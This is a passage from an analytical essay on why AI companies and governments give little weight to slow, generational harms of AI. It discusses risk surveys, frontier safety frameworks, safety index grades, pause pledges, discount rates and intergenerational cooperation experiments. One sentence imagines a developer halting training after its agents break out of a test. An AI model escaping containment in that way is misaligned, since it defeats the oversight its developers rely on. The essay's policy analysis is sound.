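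The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may have ranked low over two years because respondents saw its harms as distant or as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. For example, someone who feared deepfakes in next year's election could have given misinformation a 7 and AI a 3. Misinformation came second over two years, so its rank may reflect some short-term concern about AI.

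Most of the 33 risks scored higher over ten years than over two, but general pessimism alone doesn't explain the rise, because the order would be unchanged if every score had risen equally. Some risks fell in the ranking, including geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tariffs, sanctions and other economic tools against each other. It ranked first over two years and 19th over ten.

Longer-term concern about technology seems to have grown since most of the guidelines in Corrêa's review appeared. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows only one technological risk in the 2022 edition's ten-year top ten, "adverse tech advances" in eighth place. The 2026 edition has three: misinformation, AI and cyber insecurity. The Forum changed its list of risks between the two editions, so the ranks are not strictly comparable.

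### How the groups compare

Of the respondents, 495 (38%) came from business, 312 (24%) from academia, 169 (13%) from civil society, 129 (10%) from international organisations and 124 (10%) from governments. The World Economic Forum says the groups broadly agree about the most severe risks, and its discussion of them mentions differences on other risks but not on AI. Governments and business were particularly worried about an economic downturn over the next two years. Over the next ten years, academics had armed conflict among their top ten risks, while governments had the concentration of strategic resources and technologies.

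In the documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, company guidelines seemed to look beyond current problems less often than government ones. If companies and governments do agree about AI, this difference would suggest that they write guidelines for different purposes. This inference is tentative, because people who answer the Forum's survey may be unusually interested in global problems, whichever group they belong to. The survey's overall ranking also weights every respondent equally, so business had four times as much influence on it as governments did.

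In a second survey in the World Economic Forum's report, limited to business leaders, more than 11,000 respondents in 116 economies picked the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI was among the top five in 20 countries and came first in three. This can be consistent with a rank of 30th because each answer was about a single country, and a risk can rank near the top in 20 countries but matter little in most of the others.

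### Why ten years falls short of a generation

The survey's ten-year horizon extends only to 2036, when a child born in 2026 will be ten. The trend from two years to ten isn't a safe guide to what respondents expect at 25 years, the mark of a generational risk. They might expect AI's harms to keep growing, but they might also expect societies to have adapted by 2051, much as they expect geoeconomic confrontation to ease.

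The category is also very broad. The World Economic Forum defines it as any negative consequence of advances in AI for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". A respondent who gave it a 7 could therefore fear mass unemployment or human extinction, and the score doesn't measure how long they expected the harm to last.

The Forum's chapter on AI covers slow harms in more depth than its survey does. It describes people's skills atrophying as AI takes over their tasks, and long unemployment turning people who are young now into a "lost generation" with no role in society. The chapter presents these as scenarios for the next decade, some of them extreme, and its analysis ends at about the time many generational harms would begin.

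### What developers test for

Companies that build frontier models have a different kind of document, the frontier safety framework. The developer typically lists the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, sets thresholds, and describes the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary AI risk management that organisations currently use.

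Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a preprint Maynard published in July 2026, examines how companies choose the risks on these lists. Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He calls a risk an "orphan" if it matters to society but companies' risk management processes don't cover it.

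His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion meant using models to change people's beliefs.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The new version covered only severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would handle the problem through its usage policies and misuse investigations. Maynard points out that those responses were real but had no published thresholds, and that outsiders could no longer follow how the company's commitments changed.

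In May 2026 OpenAI brought back a similar risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in its new Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company described its approach to manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its other work. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown over that year, so he attributes the risk's return to regulators, who now influenced the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it.

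He identifies four filters that determine whether a risk stays in a framework that a company writes for itself: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He developed them from cases such as persuasion, but they also help explain why a slow harm to later generations would be left out. For example, courts might stop training interpreters because translation software is good enough, and by 2051 nobody would be able to tell when the software had misrepresented a witness.

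- **Measurability:** A developer can test in a few weeks whether a model helps a beginner to break into a server. No test before release can measure the state of a profession 25 years later.
- **Severity:** The wrongful convictions might be numerous in total, but they would happen one at a time and might never reach a threshold designed for disasters.
- **Auditability:** An outside auditor can check whether the company ran its hacking tests. It's much less clear what evidence would show that a company had protected the skill of interpreting.
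- **Competitive cost:** The obvious remedy is to sell less translation software to courts, which a rival would then supply.

The harm is also hard to attribute to any one developer. A framework covers only one company's models, but the interpreters disappear because of all the translation products on the market. Each developer could therefore truthfully report that its own latest model had made almost no difference.

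The filters are Maynard's interpretation of published documents, and only the companies know their real reasons. His paper is a preprint. It builds on a draft by Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the four companies he compares, though he spent three days rewriting it without the model's help. The documents are public, so others can check the history of the persuasion category.

### What the frameworks leave out

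According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, existing frameworks also put less emphasis on some other risks, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. In the case of surveillance, this matters for later generations because, as Patrick Breyer told the European Parliament, a future government can inherit the surveillance equipment.

The thresholds are also often vague. Frameworks typically lack numerical limits on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power. With a numerical limit, a developer would at least have to state the period it applied to. A 1% chance of disaster a year, for example, amounts to about a 22% chance over 25 years, and a company might accept the yearly risk but not the 25-year risk.

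The frameworks cover some risks to later generations. Tests for autonomy, misalignment and dangerous weapons are aimed at disasters that could be permanent, and preventing one would protect everybody born afterwards. Companies can also extend their own lists, as Google DeepMind did when it added manipulation and misalignment to its framework. Later generations benefit from the frameworks when a danger would also be a catastrophe for people alive now, but the frameworks mostly lack tests for harms that start small.

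Specialists in AI risk know about the slower kind of harm, so ignorance on their part is a weak explanation for the omission. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) divides the risks of frontier AI into five groups, one of which covers effects on society's thinking and structure that accumulate over time. It finds that current pressures are greatest in crime and misuse, false information, and attacks on critical systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how a developer could anticipate harms that emerge only after other companies have built a model into their products. A developer that wanted to test for such harms would therefore lack an agreed method.

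Legal reporting duties may not fill the gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes how OpenAI told both the public and the European AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face. A company knows when to report a break-in, which has a date and a victim, but the gradual disappearance of court interpreters would have neither.

### Grades for existential safety

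The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on how responsibly they manage AI's risks. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but seven outside experts assign the grades. The index separates current harms from "existential safety", which concerns the most extreme dangers. The table gives the July 2026 edition's grades for both, along with the overall grade.

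| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest of the index's six domains, and no company scored higher on it than on current harms. The highest grade in the institute's table is D+, although its summary states only that no company exceeds C-. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive work, including OpenAI's call for global governance institutions and Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but judged it "entirely inadequate". They also argued that "detection is not prevention", and so doubted that techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning would be enough.

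Meta, DeepSeek and xAI already had some of the worst possible marks for existential safety in the December 2025 edition, according to *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025).

The panel based its grades on 37 indicators, including four on existential safety and nine on current harms. Reviewers read public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, all collected up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute then averaged their grades. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a D means that all seven reviewers gave a D or that some gave a B and others an F.

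The choice of reviewers could also affect the result. They included David Krueger, who started the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and Stuart Russell, who has defended Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI. Their expertise is a good reason to ask them, but a panel that shared Yann LeCun's view of the danger might well have marked the companies differently.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. This also makes the grades harder to interpret, because a company that does good work in private but publishes nothing would look much like one that does no work. Missing information can't fully explain the low grades, though, since Meta and Z.ai answered and still received an F for existential safety.

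eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the index's company scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use, and recommends the index more for comparing how vendors govern themselves.

Neither the current-harms domain nor the existential one seems to cover damage that ordinary systems cause over several decades. A developer could earn an A in both without ever studying how its products affect the skills of people who grow up with them.

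The reviewers describe a range of attitudes among developers. They say Mistral's leaders downplay and sometimes dismiss the risks of frontier AI, which resembles the disbelief that Corrêa and colleagues suggested. Z.ai leaves the matter to its government, an approach the panel calls "complete passivity". The companies with the best grades accept that the danger is real, so disbelief can't explain why even they did so poorly.

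### Pledges to pause

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous to handle, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. The institute's first recommendation to the company is to reverse that change.

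The same companies have spoken in favour of slowing down. The institute notes that industry leaders retreated from their commitments "despite calling publicly for a pause". Krueger welcomed recent moves by chief executives towards a coordinated slowdown, but Russell said companies had backed away from a promise to release new systems only with adequate safety measures, and now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

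A company's leaders can sincerely call for everyone to slow down without pausing alone if they fear, as Hassabis might, that a solo pause would only help a rival. But a company with no real concern would behave the same way, because the call commits it to nothing until others agree. The reviewers lean towards the less charitable explanation for some firms. They found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

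A pause that a company carries out is stronger evidence of concern than a promise to pause, but it doesn't show whose welfare the company has in mind. If a developer halts a training run because its agents have broken out of a test, the immediate danger is to existing computers and the company's reputation. Even company heads who fear losing control of AI altogether may be thinking only of people alive now if they expect AGI within a few years.

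Concern for people alive now can overlap with concern for later generations, though. Axios quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as warning that people now may be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines live together. Those terms would have to be set soon, but would mostly affect people not yet born. A company that slowed AI development for this reason, even for only a few months, would be acting on a generational risk. The frameworks and pledges mostly address whether a model is safe to build or release, so they provide little evidence that this is the companies' reason.

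Concern for later generations would also require lasting commitments, and companies' recent record on these is poor. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion for only sixteen months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, and all four gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A voluntary commitment that a company can withdraw within two years offers little protection against a harm that takes 25 years to develop. Companies may still have good reasons to revise their rules while the technology is changing quickly, and some revisions have made the rules stricter.

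## Why harms decades away carry little weight in theory

Economic theory predicts that organisations will do little about harms several decades away, even when their leaders believe the harms are real. Part of the reason is discounting, the usual method of comparing costs that fall at different times, which gives later costs less weight.

### Discounting a distant harm

Economists convert a future cost into its present value, roughly the most it would be worth paying today to avoid it:

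PV = D/(1 + r)^t

D is the size of the harm in money, t is the number of years until it happens, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage that sets how fast the harm's present value falls as t increases. At 10%, a loss of $110 a year from now has a present value of $100, because $100 invested today at 10% would grow enough to cover it.

Suppose an AI system in use today will cause $1 billion of damage in 60 years.

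| Discount rate | Present value of the damage |
|---|---|
| 10% | $3.3 million |
| 7% | $17 million |
| 5% | $54 million |
| 3% | $170 million |
| 2% | $305 million |
| 1.4% | $434 million |

A company whose investors expect a 10% return might well use that rate for its own decisions. It would then reject a $4 million safeguard that was certain to prevent all $1 billion of damage. If the damage were due in five years, its present value at 10% would be about $621 million, far more than the safeguard's cost. Discounting can therefore help to explain the neglect of slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, but not why someone who expects superintelligence within five years would ignore it.

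Governments usually choose lower rates than companies, but the rates differ between governments and change over time. American agencies must use both 3% and 7% when they compare a regulation's costs and benefits, according to *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that an executive order by President Trump revoked the 2023 guidance, which had set a rate of 2%, and restored the 2003 version. This change in rate alone lowers the value of preventing the harm in the example from $305 million to $170 million at 3% or $17 million at 7%.

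At a 7% discount rate, most of the present value of a permanent cost falls on people alive now. OIRA puts the present value of a regulation's costs at $2.9 billion if it costs $200 million a year forever, and less than 2% of that comes from the years after the 60th.

Britain has moved in the other direction. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended cutting the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% for the first 30 years, with lower rates after that. The government adopted the 3% headline rate in its 2026 Budget, according to the University of York (2026).

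Freeman and Groom also recommended a special discount rate, starting at 1.5%, for projects that protect society from disasters, such as pandemic preparation. These projects provide the most benefit when people are worst off. On the recommended schedules, preventing £1 billion of harm in 60 years would be worth about £196 million today as an ordinary project and £475 million as protection against disaster. Work to stop AI from causing a sudden catastrophe might qualify for the special rate. A programme to preserve a profession's skills probably wouldn't, because losing them might never cause a severe economic decline.

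### The ethical part of the discount rate

Many economists derive the discount rate from the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference. It reduces the weight of people's well-being simply because it comes later.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.
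- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

The choice of δ is an ethical judgment, while g is a forecast. η depends partly on a factual question, how much people benefit from extra money, and partly on an ethical one, how much inequality between generations seems acceptable. Researchers have estimated η from insurance purchases and tax policy, but Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that the value people use isn't necessarily the one they should use.

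The best-known dispute over these numbers is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, who disagreed about how much to spend on climate change. Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used a δ of 1%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which gives 5%. Greaves attributes their disagreement almost entirely to this difference in discount rates. For a harm in 60 years, Stern's rate gives a present value about eight times as high as Nordhaus's.

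Only 0.9 of the 3.6-percentage-point gap between the two discount rates comes from δ. The rest comes from ηg, which reflects the expectation that later people will be richer and so will miss a lost dollar less. A high discount rate therefore doesn't show that someone thinks later people matter less.

The main argument for setting δ at zero is impartiality, since a headache hurts as much in 2086 as today. Greaves also describes a case in which Sarah could live in this century or the next. Living in the next century would be slightly better for her and make no difference to anyone else, yet a positive δ could make it count as the worse outcome.

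Defenders of a positive δ reply that morality lets people favour those close to them, as parents favour their own children, and that complete impartiality would demand too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations, who would probably be richer anyway. The result depends on his other assumptions. The required saving falls if η is higher, for example, because extra money then does less for those richer generations.

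Another defence of discounting appeals to democracy. People discount their own future well-being, so a government that respects its citizens' preferences should do the same. This argument is reasonable for deciding when to repair a road that those citizens will use. It is weaker for a generational harm, because the people who would bear it are not among the citizens whose preferences the government is respecting.

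Because of the ηg term, the more someone expects AI to raise economic growth, the less they should pay now to prevent its ordinary economic harms. With the δ of 0.5% and η of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend, growth of 1.5% gives a discount rate of about 2.4% before any adjustment for risk. If AI raised growth to 5%, the rate would be 6.75%, and the present value of the $1 billion harm would fall from about $245 million to $20 million.

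That reasoning holds only if the victims share in the growth. Greaves explains that the standard model uses average consumption and ignores inequality among people alive at the same time. Suppose AI made its owners rich but left the grandchildren of displaced workers poorer than their grandparents, with consumption falling by 1% a year. For those grandchildren, the same formula gives a discount rate of −0.75%, and the harm would count for about $1.57 billion, more than its face value.

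The harm can also grow over time. Clean air and wild places tend to gain value as incomes rise, and Freeman and Groom would include this in D by raising the value of natural services in line with income. Human expertise might also gain value if it became rare. If a skill worth $1 billion today gained 2% in value each year, losing it in 60 years would have a present value of $557 million at a 3% discount rate, compared with $170 million if its value stayed the same.

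British officials used to add one percentage point to the discount rate for catastrophic risk, which included the chance that society would not survive to enjoy a project's benefits. This makes sense for a bridge but is odd for a policy meant to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the danger that justifies the policy also lowers its value. Freeman and Groom kept the percentage point for ordinary projects but justified it instead by the risk that a project's benefits will rise and fall with the economy.

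Discounting works best for changes too small to alter the course of the whole economy, so it is poorly suited to evaluating extinction or permanent tyranny. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited its present-value calculations to 125 years. In *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, Tarsney calls discount rates "at best a poor proxy" for the moral considerations behind them. His argument is about climate policy, but slow harms from AI involve similar time spans and uncertainty.

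### Harms that nobody has to pay for

Even with a discount rate of zero, a company has little financial reason to prevent a harm it will never pay for. The usual ways to make a company pay are to shop elsewhere, sue, or elect a government that regulates it, and someone born in 2060 can do none of these things in 2026.

Living people can act on behalf of future generations, and many parents would. Investors offer those generations weaker protection. A share price depends on the profits buyers expect in later years, so a chief executive who ruins a company's prospects for 2050 may lower its share price today. But share prices, like annual reports, reflect only harm to the company itself.

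The law could make the company liable, but courts can't collect money the company doesn't have. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets sells a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm in 40 years. The expected harm is $1 billion, or about $307 million in present value at a 3% discount rate. For society, a $50 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worth the cost.

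The developer, by contrast, can lose at most its $2 billion, so its expected liability is $20 million. If it has an even chance of still existing in 40 years, that falls to $10 million. Discounted at 10%, this is worth about $221,000 today, so the developer would save money by leaving out the safeguard. Victims would also have to prove which product harmed them, and the legal deadline for a claim might already have passed.

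Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would charge more for dangerous products and so give developers a reason to make them safer now. However, insurers usually set prices from past claims, cap payouts and renew policies every few years, so a slow harm with no past claims is difficult to insure.

### Prevention as a public good across generations

Prevention is also a public good, which benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing. Suppose five countries face the same generational harm, and every $1 billion spent on prevention avoids $3 billion of damage, spread equally among them. A country that pays the $1 billion gets back only $600 million. If its present voters will live to enjoy a fifth of that, their share is $120 million. They would lose by paying, even though the spending avoids three times as much damage as it costs.

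Countries can deal with part of this problem by treaty, each agreeing to act if the others do. Companies can do much the same with shared safety standards. People alive now can't make that kind of agreement with people born in 2060, who have no way to offer anything in return.

Governments can borrow to make future generations pay part of the cost of preventing long-term harms. In principle, this lets the people who benefit from prevention help pay for it. But today's voters would have to choose to spend the borrowed money on prevention rather than on a hospital or a tax cut that they would enjoy themselves.

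Short terms of office make the problem worse. A minister who restricts a popular AI product faces complaints before the next election, while the benefit might arrive decades later under a successor. Few people would thank either politician, because a prevented disaster is hard to notice. Managers face a similar problem if their bonuses depend on this year's results and they expect to work elsewhere in five years.

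Politicians sometimes plan for the long term, as with pensions and railways. Both benefit people who are already alive, including workers approaching retirement and builders with contracts. Support is harder to build for preserving a skill that nobody yet misses. A later government can also reverse a long-term rule, as happened with the 2% discount rate in the United States.

### Slow feedback

A harm with no present cases is hard to study. Suppose a skill declines by 1% a year in a profession that relies on AI, and the available test has a margin of error of five percentage points. At the end of a three-year research grant, the decline would be about 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. After 25 years it would be about 22%. By then the researcher may have moved to another subject, and everyone in the profession may use AI, leaving no comparison group.

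The delay before a harm appears affects what researchers choose to work on. Someone who needs publications to get a permanent job will get results sooner from an experiment on biased hiring software, which takes a few weeks, than from a study of a harm decades away. Journals therefore publish fewer papers on distant harms, so funders see less evidence that research on them deserves money, and the lack of evidence persists even if the harms are real.

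Regulators have a similar difficulty because they usually need a broken rule, an identifiable victim or a measurable danger before they can act. A gradual decline that many products contribute to may involve none of these.

Better records would reduce the problem. A government could test the same skill every year, starting before most people in the profession used AI, and keep some training sites without AI for comparison. Researchers could then detect a decline long before the last expert retired. However, someone would have to keep paying for the tests through many years without alarming results.

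### When low concern is reasonable

Low concern can also be a sensible response to the facts. One reason is deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. An official in 1966 who wanted to protect the people of 2026 from harms caused by computers would have known nothing about social media or online fraud. Their precautions might easily have been useless or delayed something valuable.

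Uncertainty about the discount rate, however, can increase the weight of a distant harm. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed averaging the present values that different discount rates would give. If 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct, the harm in the 60-year example has an average present value of $284 million. Discounting at the average rate, 4%, would give only $95 million. Over long periods, the average present value depends mostly on the low rate, because the high rate reduces the harm's present value to almost nothing.

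Greaves explains that Weitzman gave no fundamental justification for this average, and that averaging future values produces the opposite result. Freeman and Groom still consider the case for lower rates at longer horizons robust, partly because economic growth might remain low for a long time. Doubt about the discount rate is therefore a poor reason to ignore the distant future, and a weaker one than doubt about what an action will achieve.

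People may also have little influence over events decades away. A country could spend heavily on keeping human translators, but a later government might cut the programme, or the rest of the world might stop needing them. If the spending has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a lasting difference, it can be a poor use of the budget even if the harm it is meant to prevent matters enormously.

People in the future will probably know more. They may have better ways to retrain workers, or they may find that a feared harm never happens. If they are also richer, they can repair some damage with less sacrifice than preventing it would require today.

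People who have lost their benefits because of a faulty algorithm need help now. Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of climate spending, made an economic version of this point when he argued that many unfunded projects in poor countries offered higher returns than cutting emissions. Some spending on distant AI harms could also offer lower returns than such projects. Greaves explains that this kind of comparison shows the other project is a better investment, but preventing the distant harm may still be better than spending the money on consumption now. The argument for waiting is therefore strong only if someone funds the better project.

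Derek Parfit's non-identity problem gives a more philosophical reason for low concern. Major policies affect when people meet and have children, and therefore which people are born. Suppose a society lets AI replace most of its teachers, and people born 60 years later have a worse education as a result. If the society had kept its teachers, most of those people would never have existed. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the choice made them worse off.

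Most people still think it would be wrong to use up resources and leave later generations much worse off, whoever they turn out to be. This suggests that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. The non-identity problem is therefore a stronger objection to claims for compensation than to prevention. It also doesn't apply to children already alive, who could be harmed well into the 2080s.

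### Irreversible harm and the value of keeping options open

The usual reply to the case for waiting is that some harms can't be undone. Future generations' greater knowledge is of little use if humanity is extinct or a regime has become impossible to remove, and it may come too late to recover a skill that nobody is left to teach. Freeman and Groom say that irreversible outcomes, "such as extinction or lock-in", are better handled with real options methods than with ordinary discounting. These methods value the ability to decide later, with more information.

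Suppose a country is considering whether to stop training court interpreters because translation software seems good enough. There is a 20% chance that the software has serious faults that will become clear within ten years. In present values, those faults would cost $750 million if no interpreters remained. The country has three choices:

- Stop all training, with an expected loss of 20% of $750 million, or $150 million.
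- Keep full training indefinitely, at a cost of $200 million.
- Keep a small programme for ten years at a cost of $60 million, then spend another $100 million to expand it only if the software proves faulty. The expected cost is $80 million.

A government that compared only full training with none would stop training. The small programme costs less than either option because the country pays for full training only if it turns out to need it. It also lets later people act on what they learn.

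The reply has limits, because the small programme is worthwhile only if it preserves the skill and ten years are enough to reveal the faults. If the faults took 40 years to appear, the country would have to keep paying for the programme, and stopping might become cheaper. A country also cannot preserve every skill and institution it might someday want. It needs some evidence about which losses would be serious and hard to reverse, and the slow feedback described above makes that evidence scarce.

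Caution can also cause irreversible harm. If a delay in medical AI postponed a cure by five years, no later policy could bring back the people who died in the meantime. Irreversibility alone therefore favours cheap measures that keep both possibilities open, such as maintaining a small group of trained people while hospitals use the software, rather than restrictions on AI.

The argument for waiting is strongest for harms that are repairable, hard to predict and likely to fall on richer people, and much weaker when a decision made now might be impossible to correct later. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* partly reflects this difference by providing extra advice for proposals with effects beyond 50 years that involve practically "irreversible wealth transfers between generations".

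### Beliefs and incentives

Corrêa and colleagues suggested that the AI community might not know about long-term problems, or might think they are unreal, not urgent, or less urgent than others. The mechanisms above fit some of these explanations better than others, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

| Mechanism | Closest explanation | What might increase concern |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Not urgent, or less urgent than other problems | A lower discount rate, or an earlier expected date |
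| No customers, claimants or voters among those harmed | None of the four | Someone with the legal power to act for later people |
| Liability limits | None of the four | Compulsory insurance |
| Prevention as a public good | None of the four | Binding agreements to share the cost |
| Short terms of office | None of the four | Bodies that outlast a single government |
| Slow feedback | Lack of knowledge, or doubt that the harm is real | Repeated measurements over decades |
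| Deep uncertainty and little control | Doubt that the harm is real, or less urgent than other problems | Evidence that a precaution works |
| Urgent needs now | Less urgent than other problems | More money and staff |

The list from the guidelines review omits a fifth explanation, which is incentives. Even if the developer in the liability example knew about the risk, believed in it and considered it urgent, it would still save money by leaving out the safeguard. Explaining the danger more clearly to its directors wouldn't change that.

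In practice, incentives also affect beliefs. A company has a reason not to look for a slow harm if finding one would force it to spend money, and its staff may then honestly report that they know of no problem. Researchers can't easily distinguish this kind of ignorance from the ordinary kind using documents and surveys. Laboratory experiments make this easier, because researchers can vary what people stand to gain while giving everyone the same information.

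## What experiments show about choices that affect later generations

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could use up a pool of resources or leave some for strangers who would play after them. Everyone whose choices counted had passed a quiz on the rules, so players who emptied the pool knew how this would affect the next group.

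### The intergenerational goods game

Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money. Each takes between 0 and 20 units. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for five new players. If they take more, it stays empty, and every later generation earns nothing from the game. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another, so a game should last five generations on average.

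Later players cannot affect earlier ones, so someone who cares only about money will take all 20 units. If everybody does this, the first group earns 100 units and later groups earn nothing. If everybody takes 10, each group earns 50, for an expected total of 250 units over the whole game.

Hauser and colleagues ran 20 games in which each player decided alone. About 68% of the players took 10 units or fewer, but that wasn't enough to keep most of the pools full. Of the 18 games that reached a second generation, only four still had a full pool by then. Two had a full pool in the third generation, and none did in the fourth.

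In another 20 games, the players voted. Each proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. The pool stayed full to the end in all 20 games.

The team also tried less favourable conditions and a version in which the vote bound only three of the five players. The table's last column gives the share of all generations that left a full pool, including those that inherited an empty one.

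| Who decides | Chance of another generation | Most the group can safely take | Generations that left a full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 80% | 50 units | 6% |
| Vote binds everyone | 80% | 50 units | 100% |
| Vote binds everyone | 70% | 50 units | 94% |
| Vote binds everyone | 60% | 50 units | 89% |
| Vote binds everyone | 80% | 40 units | 81% |
| Vote binds everyone | 80% | 30 units | 71% |
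| Vote binds three of five | 80% | 50 units | 32% |

Lowering the safe limit from 50 units to 30 cut each player's fair share from 10 units to 6, so players had to give up more. More groups emptied the pool, even though players knew just as much about the harm as before. This supports the idea that incentives matter even when people understand the consequences. Reducing the chance of another generation, which works like a higher discount rate, had a smaller effect.

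### Why voting worked

In an ordinary public goods game, selfish players would vote to cooperate because they share the proceeds. In this game, the proceeds go to other people, so a selfish player would still vote to take 20 units, and a selfish majority would empty the pool.

Voting reduces the number of cooperative players a group needs to save the pool. Suppose each player has a 68% chance of cooperating by taking 10 units and otherwise takes 20. When players decide alone, all five must cooperate, which has about a 15% chance of happening. When they vote, three cooperative players are enough, and the chance of saving the pool rises to 81%.

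Voting also made more people cooperate. With voting, 88% of players proposed 10 units or fewer, which makes the chance of saving the pool almost 99%. Hauser and colleagues think many players are conditional cooperators, who will make a sacrifice if they expect others to do the same. A vote protects them because nobody in the group can take more than anyone else. In a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, the team left open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did.

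If confidence alone had led 88% of players to cooperate without a vote, there would have been only about a 53% chance that all five players in a group cooperated, so nearly half the groups would still have emptied the pool.

The partial vote failed for the same reason. Two players who were free to take 20 units each could undo the restraint of the other three. To see what would happen in longer games, the researchers simulated 15 generations by drawing at random from real players' choices. About 84% of pools survived when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three. The perfect record in the actual voting games was therefore partly due to their short length, an average of 3.7 generations.

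### Hauser on artificial intelligence

Most research on such games is about climate change. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) reviews whether AI could help people cooperate with later generations, either as a player or as a designer of the rules.

In the studies Hauser reviews, groups that included AI players cooperated at best about as much as all-human groups. Using AI to design rules looks more promising. Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to manage a shared resource, and people sustained the resource better under the system's policy than under standard rules designed by humans. The policy distributed gains in proportion to contributions when the resource was small, and more equally as it grew.

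But those players belonged to a single generation, so the AI could reward people for their restraint. People not yet born can't repay anyone, which removes one of the designer's strongest tools. When Hauser wrote, researchers had not yet focused on how people and AI interact in intergenerational dilemmas.

He also warns that the search for solutions could become a dilemma of this kind. Each generation might use more AI, partly for its own benefit and partly in the hope of helping its successors, and consume more energy and non-renewable resources without finding solutions. "The more AI we use today, the greater the costs to future generations," he writes.

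This is too strong as a general rule, because an AI system that prevented more emissions than it caused would lower those costs. Hauser doesn't estimate whether AI will do so. The game is also an imperfect model for energy use, since taking one unit too many ruins the pool for good, while damage from emissions mostly builds up gradually. His argument is still useful because it applies to people with good intentions. A company could sincerely expect its models to help solve climate change, and leave later generations with higher costs if they don't. He adds that some people may use the promise of a future technology as an excuse not to pay for prevention now.

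### How people judge human extinction

In the goods game, players decide how much to leave for a later group. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people about human extinction, which would leave no later groups. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

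The question, adapted from Derek Parfit, separates two reasons for fearing extinction. People who think mainly about the victims will choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. Survivors could rebuild after the smaller catastrophe, so those more concerned with humanity's lost future will choose the second. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

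| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Survival leads to a long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

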